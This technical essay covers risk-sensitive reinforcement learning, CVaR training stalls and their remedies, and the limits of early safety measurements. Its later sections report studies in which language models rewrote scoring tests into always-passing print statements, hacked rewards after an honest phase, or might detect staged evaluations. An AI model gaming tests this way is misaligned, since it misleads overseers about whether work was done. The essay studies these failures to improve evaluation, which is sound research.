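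An agent that makes the opposite mistake, overvaluing the gamble, corrects it by continuing to gamble. If the sure payment is 6, an agent that wins at first keeps gambling until its average falls below 6, which is certain to happen eventually.

Continued exploration removes the effect when the gamble has the higher mean. Suppose the agent picks an option at random in one round out of ten. After a first payoff of 0, it tries the gamble about once every 20 rounds and needs about six more tries, on average, to bring its estimate of the gamble back to 4 or above. That takes roughly 120 rounds, or 1,200 if it explores in only one round out of a hundred. The agent may stop favoring the gamble again, but in the long run its estimate approaches 5 and it settles on the gamble.

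Exploration alone does not prevent risk aversion when the options have equal means. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied ε-greedy, which chooses the option with the highest average observed reward except for occasional random picks. If the agent explores less and less but never stops entirely, the probability that it chooses a sure 0 over an even gamble between +1 and −1 approaches one.

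The agent gambles less often because the running total of the gamble's payoffs spends more time below zero than above it. With exploration fixed at 10%, the agent gambles in 95% of rounds when the total is above zero, but only when exploring, in 5% of rounds, when it is below. The total therefore moves more slowly below zero. Its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the gambling rate, so it is about 4.4 times as large above as below. Since the total must average zero, it spends about 4.4 times as long below, and the agent takes the gamble in only about 22% of rounds.

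Preferring the safer of two options with equal means does not lower the agent's average reward, but in a simulation by Haupt and Narayanan the preference also lasted a long time when the risky option was slightly better. They give two ways to make the agent risk-neutral in the long run. One is to add a large enough bonus for rarely tried options. The other, which works for two options with equal means if the agent explores enough, is to divide each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that option. Dividing by the probability itself, the standard way to remove bias from such estimates, made the agent risk-seeking in their simulations.

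### Telling the causes apart

Deep reinforcement learning agents can also be more cautious than their settings imply. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained five agents with memory, each with a different risk parameter, on many problems with a choice between a sure and a risky payoff. The agent set to be risk-neutral still appeared slightly risk-averse, and the experiment did not establish why.

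If an agent takes a sure 4 over the gamble on 10 or 0, an observer could narrow down the cause with two tests. In the first, the observer makes the agent gamble many times, as in the single-symbol trials in the study by Niv and colleagues, and then offers the choice again. In the second, the observer doubles the gamble's payoffs to 20 or 0, makes the agent take this new gamble many times, and then offers a choice between it and a sure 7.

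| Why the agent first took the 4 | After many forced gambles | Gamble of 20 or 0 against a sure 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral learning, bad luck | Gambles | Gambles |
| Unequal steps, κ = 0.25 | Takes the 4 | Gambles |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | Takes the 4 | Takes the 7 |

Forced experience corrects the unlucky agent's estimate but does not change the other two agents' preferences. The second test works because the values learned with κ scale in proportion to the stakes, while those learned with exponential utility do not.

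Neither test shows whether a designer put the exponential in the objective or in the update. For a single decision, an agent that maximises exponential utility and one that applies the exponential to its prediction errors learn the same certainty equivalents, so they make the same final choices. An observer can infer from those choices how the agent values gambles, but needs to know its learning rule to identify the objective it was given.

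## Why risk-averse training can stall

In the hot stove effect, an agent undervalues a good option because it has stopped trying it. A risk-averse agent can also fail while still trying the good option often, if its updates exclude the episodes where that option succeeds. The best-studied case is policy-gradient training for CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

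The standard algorithm runs a batch of N episodes and finds q, the return that marks off the worst fraction α of them. It then estimates the gradient as

(1/(αN)) Σ (R − q) ∇log P(τ),

where the sum includes only episodes with R ≤ q. With α = 0.05 and N = 400, about 20 episodes determine the update and the other 380 have no effect on its direction. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success". Some high returns come from luck and others from good decisions, but the update discards both.

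The agent can usually still learn which actions to avoid, but not when more than a fraction α of the policy's episodes share the same lowest return. In that case, q normally equals that return, so R − q is zero for every episode in the sum and the gradient is zero. A better estimator would not help, because the objective is flat at this point. After any small change to the policy, more than a fraction α of episodes would still have the lowest return, so CVaR would not change.

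The only way out is an unrepresentative batch in which almost no episodes have the lowest return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of this happening within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(b − α)²).

In the example, α = 0.05, b = 0.25 and N = 400. About 100 episodes in each batch should have the lowest return, but escape requires a batch with no more than about 20. The chance of this happening even once in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape less likely, because the chance falls exponentially as N grows.

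Earlier convergence proofs for CVaR training assumed continuous returns, which rules out ties. But ties are common in practice, for example when every episode where the agent achieves nothing gets the same score.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. When present, the guard takes a random amount, 32 points on average. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose from the extra steps on the long route, so the short route has the higher mean return. For CVaR at α = 0.05, the long route is better because the guard sometimes takes far more than 32 points.

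At the start of training, about 70% of episodes took the short route and 10% the long one. Standard CVaR training soon taught the agent to avoid the short route, and by around the 15th update it took the long route in up to half of episodes. None of these successes was among the worst 5%, so none contributed to an update. From about the tenth update, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal and scored −32. The gradient for those batches was zero, and most of the remaining changes came from momentum, the running average of past gradients that Adam keeps. In the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes ended at −32.

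| Training method | Mean return | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Remedy of Greenberg and colleagues | 2 | −7 |

Under the CVaR criterion, wandering for a return of −32 is better than taking the short route, but the long route is much better than either, and the agent had found it hundreds of times. A CVaR version of distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of the mean, also ended with −32 on both measures, so the failure is not specific to policy gradients.

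The limit on step penalties makes wandering score better. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) removed that limit, so an agent that never reached the goal scored about −161, against a CVaR of −54 for the risk-neutral policy. Even then, the agent did not learn to reach the goal in any of the six standard CVaR runs. In a betting game, the same algorithm learned to bet almost nothing. The agent started with 16 tokens and made six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning, and the objective was CVaR at α = 0.2. Never betting has a CVaR of zero, whereas staking an eighth of the current tokens every time has a CVaR of about +1.2.

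### Starting risk-neutral and oversampling hazards

Greenberg and colleagues propose a remedy called CeSoR, which has two parts. The first is a schedule for the risk level α. Training starts at α = 1, where CVaR is the ordinary mean and every episode contributes to the update. The level then falls linearly to its target over the first 80% of training, which was 200 of the 250 updates in the maze.

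The second part changes the training conditions. After each batch, the algorithm shifts the guard's probability and average charge towards the values seen in the episodes with the worst returns. It still draws 20% of episodes from the original conditions, and it reweights the others to correct for the shift. If the algorithm could sample directly from the worst fraction α of episodes, it would need much less data, because the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by a factor of at least 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05.

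In the maze, neither oversampling nor the α schedule worked alone. Without the schedule, the agent still failed to learn from its successes. When only the schedule was used, the agent learned the short route during the risk-neutral phase. By the time α was low enough to make that route unattractive, the agent no longer tried the long one and so could not learn it. Pretraining with a risk-neutral algorithm also led to the short route.

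It is less clear why oversampling made the agent choose the long route. With exact reweighting, oversampling leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only reduces its noise. But Greenberg and colleagues limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so episodes with very large charges could count for more than they should. This limit may explain some of the extra caution, but the experiment did not test its effect separately.

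CeSoR also did well in two other tasks, both with α = 0.01. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', and it avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. Standard CVaR training did worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR.

In the other task, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, with rare surges in demand. Standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR usually kept five and added more during surges. Its CVaR cost was 17% lower than that of standard CVaR training and 44% lower than that of risk-neutral training, while its average cost was only 7% above the risk-neutral agent's.

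The method requires control over the hazards during training, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. The schedule alone does not require this control, and others have adopted it. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which addresses problems where the only decision is when to stop, combines a gradual change in the tail level with a soft penalty at each time step.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

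Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid the need to control the environment. Their agent follows the policy

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a|s),

where πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and the weight w(s) depends on the state. CVaR training adjusts only π′ and w. The risk-neutral part can learn from every stored episode, and because it seeks out high returns, it lifts some of the worst episodes off the common lowest score.

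The method assumes that the agent needs to be cautious only in some states. A version of the Guarded Maze fits this assumption well, because the two routes require different actions mainly near the start. Standard CVaR training had a gradient of exactly zero most of the time there. The mixture agent, which was given a good risk-neutral policy in advance, learned to take the long route and relied on π′ mainly near the start. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, where one direction led to noisy rewards, standard CVaR agents barely moved, while mixture agents moved in the safe direction.

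In the driving game, the mixture did slightly worse than CeSoR but needed no control over the other car. Adding the risk-level schedule to the mixture sped up early learning without changing the final average return.

The assumption can fail. In the LunarLander task of Luo and colleagues, a spacecraft received a noisy reward for landing on the right. The noise averaged zero, so landing on the left to avoid it did not lower the average reward. Mead and colleagues added a bonus of 70 for landing on the right, so the risk-neutral policy favored the right while the risk-averse policy favored the left. The mixture agent then learned the risk-neutral policy.

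### Capping the return

Mead and colleagues cap returns at C instead of discarding good episodes, so the agent maximises the average of min(R, C). If C is the α-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy, both objectives lead to the same optimum. This follows from the earlier formula for CVaR, the maximum over η of η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)]. Setting η = C in the formula gives exactly the CVaR of the best policy, and a value no higher than the CVaR of any other policy. Since min(R, C) = C − max(C − R, 0), a policy that maximises the capped average also maximises this value, so its CVaR is at least as high as the best policy's.

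Capping is thus a reward transformation with a concave utility function, whose slope is 1 up to C and 0 beyond it. Like the logarithmic betting agent, the capped agent can receive the change in utility as its reward at each step.

Nobody knows the cap C in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from the current policy's returns and never lets it fall below a minimum that the user supplies. If the cap equals the return from doing nothing, successes and wasted episodes count the same and the gradient can vanish again. If the cap is above every return, it has no effect and the agent is risk-neutral. The user therefore needs to know roughly what return a do-nothing policy gets and set the minimum slightly higher.

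In the harder Guarded Maze, all six capped runs learned the long route. Mead and colleagues also ran CVaR training with the stronger algorithm PPO. Of those six runs, two learned the long route, one learned the short route and three never reached the goal reliably. In a discrete-grid version of the maze, both methods found the long route, but capping needed about half as many steps.

The results depended heavily on the minimum cap. Setting it to the theoretically correct C worked best in the betting game, but in the mazes it led agents to the short route. This fits the analysis above, since early returns are mostly below C and the agent begins as if it were risk-neutral. In LunarLander, capping worked reliably only when the minimum came from a trained risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to learn.

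### Learning from quantiles

CVaR is the average of the return's quantiles below α. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses a weighted sum of CVaR and this average as its objective. The two are equal, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent can estimate the gradient of the quantiles from all of its data.

The agent learns a function v(s, u), the u-quantile of the return from state s onwards. An action's advantage is u minus the probability that the reward plus a randomly drawn quantile of the next state's return falls below v(s, u). The agent therefore favours actions that fall short of v(s, u) with probability less than u, and it can make this comparison at every step of every episode, whether the episode's return is high or low.

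Luo and Delage compared the remedies over ten runs per task, with only 20 episodes per update. In the maze, their agent quickly settled on the long route. Capping also earned high returns but did not find the long route in every run, even with the correct C. A method that weights rewards by the predicted chance that an episode will end in the tail made progress at first but then failed. In LunarLander, only the quantile method came close to landing on the left every time. In a pendulum task, it was the only one that quickly learned to earn high returns and reliably avoided the noisy region.

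In the last two tasks the noise averaged zero, so caution did not lower the agent's average return. The method has therefore not been tested on a conflict between caution and average return like the one that made the mixture fail. It also depends on accurate quantile estimates, and it is not known whether its quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage suggest fading out the quantile term, which would give the method the same convergence guarantees as standard CVaR training, but training could still stall if the worst returns are still tied at that stage.

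### How much carries over to exponential utility

Exponential utility can give an episode a negligible weight, though never exactly zero. At β = −0.1, an episode with a return of 200 has about 2 billionths of the weight of one with a return of 0, so an agent that uses these raw weights learns almost entirely from low-return episodes.

The remedy is the baseline 1/β. Suppose 90% of episodes return 0 and the rest return 200. With the baseline, the exponential agent's advantage is +10 for each success and −1.1 for each failure, compared with +180 and −20 for a risk-neutral agent. The exponential agent's advantages are 18 times smaller, so a larger step size can compensate. CVaR training at α = 0.05 gives every episode an advantage of zero, so changing the step size has no effect.

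The next table shows how much a small increase in the success rate improves each objective, relative to the risk-neutral one, when a success is worth 200 and a failure 0.

| Success rate | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Exponential utility, β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 20 | 5.0 |

Both objectives place the most weight on eliminating the last few failures. The exponential objective still rises whenever the success rate improves, though slowly at first, as in the earlier success-or-failure task.

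Among successful episodes, the entropic objective behaves more like CVaR. If 10% of episodes still return 0, the advantages of a return of 100 and a return of 200 differ by less than 0.005, so the agent gets almost no signal to improve on 100 until the failures are nearly gone. After that, the entropic advantage recovers, but the gradient of the plain exponential objective stays tiny, so an agent trained on it with a fixed step size can settle on a safe but mediocre policy.

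The Guarded Maze illustrates the difference. From the average returns in the first table, the short route earns about 10.4 before any charge and the long route about 2. Ignoring other variation, an exponential agent prefers the long route once β is below about −0.008. With β = −0.01 and a batch in which 90% of episodes wander and return −32 while 10% take the long route, each long-route episode has an advantage of +26.7. That is not far below the risk-neutral +30.6, whereas CVaR training would give it zero. Greenberg and colleagues did not test exponential utility, but this calculation suggests that the flat tail would not stop such an agent from learning.

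Noise might stall training. The guard's charge follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 32, so the weights have infinite variance once |β| reaches 1/64, or about 0.016. When |β| reaches 1/32, the certainty equivalent of the short route is minus infinity. The agent therefore prefers the long route and can estimate its gradient with finite variance only in a narrow range of β, from about −0.008 to −0.016. If β is more negative, a few enormous charges would dominate the updates.

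Another kind of stall affects every objective, including the risk-neutral one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that earns 1 for a success, a smaller reward for a safe fallback answer and 0 for an error. When one of these outcomes has probability p, the length of the policy gradient is at most a constant times 1 − p. A model that gives the fallback answer 99.9% of the time is therefore very slow to learn how to succeed. Risk-averse agents are more prone to this stall when their objective pushes them towards the fallback early in training.

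### Which remedies transfer, and what a schedule costs

The mixture policy changes how the agent represents its behaviour but keeps the same objective, so it should work with exponential utility under the same assumption about where caution is needed. Oversampling hazards should also work with exponential utility. Ideally, it would sample from the adversary's distribution in the dual form, which would make the exponential weights equal, but this too requires control over the environment.

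Capping and quantile gradients help less with exponential utility because it already uses every episode and its value function obeys a step-by-step recursion. The quantile method also relies on CVaR being a plain average of quantiles, which the entropic risk measure is not.

A schedule transfers most directly. The agent can start at β = 0 and move gradually to its target, which keeps the weights smaller and less noisy early on. But the agent must then take more risk during training. In the Guarded Maze, with a linear schedule and a target of −0.01, the short route stays optimal until β passes −0.008, about 80% of the way through. Over a 200-update schedule with 400 episodes per update, an agent that always took the short route until then would meet the guard about 13,000 times. The standard CVaR agent, which began to avoid the short route almost at once, met the guard fewer than 1,000 times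 in its first 15 updates.

Those encounters use only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot each would be an accident or a near miss. The schedule can also fail the way it did without oversampling, if the agent has stopped trying the long route by the time β makes it attractive.

CVaR training needs a schedule or some other remedy because its gradient can be exactly zero at the target risk level. In this maze, an agent using the exponential transformation could start at β = −0.01, and each success would still give it 87% of the risk-neutral advantage, so a schedule would add risk for little gain. A schedule is more useful when |β| times the spread of returns is large and the exponential weights would otherwise make early gradients too noisy to follow.

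## What safe behaviour early in training shows

An agent whose training has stalled can still have no accidents. In the Guarded Maze, an agent that wanders until the episode ends never meets the guard, so it would look perfectly safe if judged by the number of those encounters. A low accident count early in training may also not last. The agent may not yet be skilled enough to reach the hazard, or a rare disaster may not have happened yet. Its risk aversion may weaken as it earns more reward, or its designers may have scheduled the risk parameter to change.

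### Too unskilled to cause harm

Agents encounter some hazards mainly when they are close to succeeding. In a hypothetical task, 10% of successful episodes involve a violation, such as breaking something near the goal, and failed episodes involve none. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time commits a violation in 0.2% of its episodes, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time does so in 9%. The skilled agent looks 45 times as dangerous per episode, although both agents commit violations in the same share of their successful episodes.

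A risk-averse objective can create such a gap just by slowing learning. In the earlier calculation for a success-or-failure task, the agent with β = −4 succeeded 2% of the time after 200 time units, while the risk-neutral agent succeeded 99% of the time. Adding the same hazard to that task, with no effect on reward, gives violation rates of 0.2% for the risk-averse agent and 9.9% for the risk-neutral one. Neither agent has an incentive to avoid the hazard, and both are converging to the same policy.

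The violation rate can even rise while an agent becomes more careful. If violations per success fall from 10% to 1% as the success rate rises from 2% to 90%, the overall violation rate rises from 0.2% to 0.9%. This reasoning applies only to harm that takes skill to cause. A robot that falls because it can't yet balance, for example, will fall less often with practice.

Granados and Pacheco plotted the share of steps that their simulated robots spent in the noisy region next to the average return, which helps to tell caution from incompetence. HalfCheetah's noisy region begins three units from its starting point, so a robot that cannot yet run never gets there. Few visits therefore indicate caution only once the return shows that the robot can move. Their agent passed this check by the end of training. In a small grid world with a cliff, their agent trained at β = −10 could not reach the goal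 because its value estimates had exploded. A count of falls alone might not distinguish such an agent from a careful one.

The clearest measurements of this confusion come from language-model agents that operate phones. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 moments from real phone sessions at which the next action could cause harm, such as a subscription page that appears while the user is trying to download a song. The agent can take the safe action (ask before paying), take the unsafe one (pay), or do nothing useful, for example by tapping somewhere irrelevant. The main analysis used the 684 moments that a program could score. Four of the eight agents show the range of results, in percent:

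| Agent | Success on ordinary tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

AutoGLM did no harm in 90.5% of these moments, slightly better than Gemini, but it chose the safe action in only 19.0%. If it acted as often as Gemini and kept its own ratio of safe to unsafe choices, its unsafe rate would rise from 9.5% to about 24%. Tang and colleagues also found that agents did nothing useful more often when they could not see the screen, which supports the view that failing to do anything useful reflects a lack of ability. However, this comparison is between different models and does not follow one model through training.

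*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports a similar pattern within single models, in which agents given harmful instructions may "fail safely" on harder tasks because they plan poorly.

An agent can also score well on safety because it misunderstands its environment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grid worlds for testing safety into text. One of them tests whether an agent lets itself be shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect safety score of 41.27 on this test, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it. A model that read the grid correctly might behave differently.

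### Disasters that have not happened yet

Suppose a policy causes a disaster in one episode out of a thousand. The chance of seeing no disasters in 500 episodes is 0.999^500, or about 61%. With 95% confidence, 500 episodes without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above about 0.6%, which is six times the true rate. An observer would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

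Lack of skill makes the problem worse. If the disaster can happen only in successful episodes, an agent with a 2% success rate has about 10 chances to cause it in 500 episodes, and 99% of such runs contain no disaster.

A risk-averse objective offers no protection before the agent's first disaster, because it can only put more weight on bad outcomes that the agent has already experienced. Suppose an ordinary episode returns 10 and one episode in 1,000 ends in a disaster that returns −90. At β = −0.1 the policy's certainty equivalent is −21.4, but before the first disaster the agent estimates it at 10. The agent would therefore choose this policy over a sure 5, even though the sure 5 is far better under its own objective.

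In this case, the agent's safety record deteriorates more than its behaviour does. The first disaster may well make the agent more careful, since a risk-averse update weights disasters very heavily. But an observer who used the earlier clean record to measure the risk would have been wrong from the start.

### Caution that fades as returns grow

With logarithmic utility, improvement itself can remove the caution. Suppose an agent has collected W points and can accept an even gamble that adds 12 or subtracts 10. It accepts if

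log(W + 12) + log(W − 10) > 2 log W,

which simplifies to 2W > 120, or W > 60. With 10 points or fewer it refuses however large the possible gain, because losing would leave it with nothing or less, where the logarithm is minus infinity or undefined.

Early in training, an agent might reach this choice with 40 points and refuse. After it has learned to collect 80 points first, it accepts. Neither its utility function nor the 60-point threshold below which it should refuse has changed. The effect occurs with any utility function whose risk aversion, −u″/u′, falls as the return rises. For the logarithm, risk aversion at return W is 1/W. For the square root it is half as large, and the agent starts accepting at about 30 points.

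Exponential utility keeps the same risk aversion at every total, so an agent with β below about −0.0166 always refuses this gamble and one with β above it always accepts. Its choices depend instead on the size of the stakes:

| Points before the gamble | Even gamble | Logarithmic utility | Exponential utility, β = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +12 or −10 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 80 | +12 or −10 | Accepts | Accepts |
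| 80 | +24 or −20 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 160 | +24 or −20 | Accepts | Refuses |

If the stakes grow in proportion to the total, the logarithmic agent's attitude to risk stays constant and the exponential agent becomes more cautious. This is why the log-trained agent in the betting game could stake a quarter of its wealth at every level, such as 25 when it owns 100 and 2,500 when it owns 10,000. Its possible losses therefore grow with its wealth.

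An exponential agent can lose its caution in another way. The penalty for variability is roughly |β|/2 times the variance of the return, so it changes as the spread of returns changes during training. Many implementations also divide rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. If the designer applies β = −1 to these rescaled rewards, the effective risk parameter in the original units is −1 divided by that standard deviation. As the agent improves and the standard deviation of its returns grows from 10 to 100, the effective β moves from −0.1 to −0.01. The agent first refuses the gamble of +12 or −10 and later accepts it, although β in the code stays the same.

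### Schedules that change the risk parameter

Designers sometimes change an agent's attitude to risk on purpose during training. The CVaR schedule described earlier starts out risk-neutral and ends risk-averse, so the agent should look more dangerous at first than it will be later. A schedule in the opposite direction makes the agent look safer at first than it will be later. Suppose β rises steadily from −0.2 to 0 over 1,000 updates, and the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 10 or 0. If it always follows its current objective, it takes the sure 4 for the first 590 updates and gambles from then on, so an unbroken run of safe choices up to update 500 is not evidence that it will still choose safely at update 600.

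Starting cautiously can make training safer. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes algorithms that schedule a safety budget, which limits how much harm an agent may cause, and reports that they can greatly reduce violations during training. However, its results also show that learning curves can be misleading. In one environment, the curves looked stable even though some runs reached a return of 15 and others only 5.

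An explicit schedule for β should not mislead anyone who reads the training code, and an evaluator can test the agent under the final setting. The value of β is harder to predict when a rule adapts it to the data. TTT-Discover, for example, raises β automatically as the gaps between rewards shrink, so its designers don't know in advance what β will be at any given step.

### Harmful behaviour that appears late

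Capable agents trained without safety constraints often run into hazards. Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks that record unsafe events as a separate cost. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that unconstrained agents achieved high returns there while violating the limits on this cost. These results are from the end of training, so they don't show when the unsafe behaviour began.

Studies of reward hacking give better evidence on timing. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the tests that scored their code. The models went through three phases:

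- In roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but most of these failed because the new tests contained checks that the model's own code could not pass.
- Between steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly.
- After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. This soon dominated training.

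The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. An evaluator who looked only at step 20 would have seen mostly honest work. An evaluator who counted only successful cheating would also have missed the warning in the first phase, when the models tended to cheat but lacked the skill to succeed.

When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly throughout, but Llama-3.2-3B still relapsed. Both models relapsed earlier when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The honest phase therefore lasted only as long as honest solutions brought enough reward, and an observer could not have discovered this from the models' behaviour during that phase.

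In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the timing of hacking on a larger scale, with 325 training runs on programming problems. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited a loophole. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach this point than one that hacked less. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem also led to very different onsets for the same starting model.

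Even among runs of the same recipe, the median onset of hacking in five runs differed from the median in five others by 24% on average. A simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to ten complete runs of a smaller model had a lower error, 11%. Late hacking is thus partly predictable, but the prediction relied on the model's initial behaviour and on other runs that researchers had followed long enough to see how hacking develops.

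In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned from scores with a known bias, such as favouring self-praise. In most settings, the biased score kept rising after a certain training step while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. That step varied widely, and two of the settings produced no reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao likewise found that reinforcement learning raised the reward the model could observe but did not improve hidden safety scores, and sometimes lowered them. They attribute this to early competence, meaning that the models settled on a high-reward strategy before they had discovered a safer one.

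These language-model studies show that harmful behaviour can appear late. None used a risk-sensitive objective, so they do not show whether risk aversion delays, prevents or temporarily hides that behaviour. There is little direct evidence on risk-sensitive agents. Granados and Pacheco recorded hazard visits throughout training in their robot experiments, but they aimed to compare algorithms and did not test whether few early visits predict few later ones. The account of logarithmic utility above is a calculation, and a training experiment could give a different result.

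### What early caution is worth

Early caution is useful in itself when an agent trains in the real world, because accidents there cause damage. It can also help the agent learn. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trained a network to estimate the risk of failure and used it to keep exploration mostly within safe behaviour. This reduced accidents and made learning faster and steadier, since the unconstrained agent kept trying unsafe policies that ended episodes early with little reward. In a cube-rotation task, however, the constraint was too strict, and the agent failed less often but performed worse than the unconstrained one.

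Researchers often measure safety during training by the average cost over the whole training period. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that this average doesn't show how severe the unsafe episodes are, and proposes measuring the length of the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. A robot that spends 20 steps in a row inside a hazard has the same average cost as one that enters it 20 separate times for one step each, but its longest unsafe run is 20 steps instead of 1.

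Slow learning can reduce the number of violations early in training without preventing any in the long run. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 successes to master a task, and 10% of successes involve a violation. It will commit about 100 violations before it masters the task, however long that takes. Halfway through training, a slower learner has committed fewer violations only because more of them are still to come. A more cautious agent would commit fewer violations per success.

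A low accident rate early in training is therefore weak evidence that the finished agent will be safe, unless the agent could have caused harm and had enough opportunities to do so. An agent that repeatedly reaches a hazard, understands it and turns away provides stronger evidence than one that never reaches it.

### Fairer comparisons

Comparing agents at equal competence removes much of the effect of learning speed. In the success-or-failure task, the agents with β = −4, 0 and +4 reach a 50% success rate at very different times. With the hypothetical 10% hazard, all three have a 5% violation rate when they reach it, so the comparison correctly shows that they are equally reckless. Comparing them after equal training time would have made the risk-averse agent look by far the safest.

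Two agents with the same average success may have learned different tasks, one the harmless ones and the other the dangerous ones. A better comparison matches agents task by task, or places them directly in the dangerous situation, as Tang and colleagues did.

Dividing violations by successes also corrects for competence, but the ratio is undefined for an agent that never succeeds, and failures unrelated to safety can raise it. Dividing by the number of times the agent faced the hazard avoids these problems but doesn't count staying away from the hazard as safe behaviour. The phone benchmark's measure, the share of relevant actions that were safe, has a related weakness. AutoGLM took a relevant action in only about 195 of the 684 moments, probably the easier ones, so its 66.7% and Gemini's 85.7% come from different sets of situations.

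Whatever the ratio, an evaluator should report its parts separately. *LiveClawBench* (2026) scores agents on 12 safety cases by combining task completion with deductions for violations such as leaking private data. The most capable model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3, while GLM-5.1 had the highest safety score, 59.5. This suggests safety does not simply follow from capability, but readers can't tell from a combined score whether a model lost points by causing harm or by leaving the task unfinished. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) illustrates the value of separate figures. In a navigation task, its method, which uses expert demonstrations to teach caution, cut the safety cost from 49 to 34 and was the only one tested that lowered the cost while still making progress on the task.

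Training should also continue well after the agent becomes competent, in several independent runs. The programming experiments show that a few more steps or a different random seed can change the conclusion.

The most efficient way to test for rare disasters is to create the dangerous conditions on purpose. Suppose an emergency arises in one episode in a thousand. An evaluator who stages it 500 times and sees the agent fail in 150 of them can estimate the failure rate in emergencies at 30%, give or take about 4 percentage points, and the overall disaster rate at 0.03%. Waiting for 500 natural emergencies would take about 500,000 episodes. Greenberg and colleagues oversampled dangerous conditions to train their agent, and the same control over the simulator would allow such a test. However, evaluators can stage only the emergencies they think of, and a capable model may detect that the situation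 is artificial.

### An example from frontier AI

The difference between harmlessness and safety also matters for the most advanced AI models. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Its first claim is about ability, namely that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Other claims are about the models' tendencies (for example, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed) and about the measures that would limit the harm.

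Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Its reasoning resembles the case of the agent with a 2% success rate, in that limited ability is a good reason to expect little harm now, but not from a more capable successor. One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".
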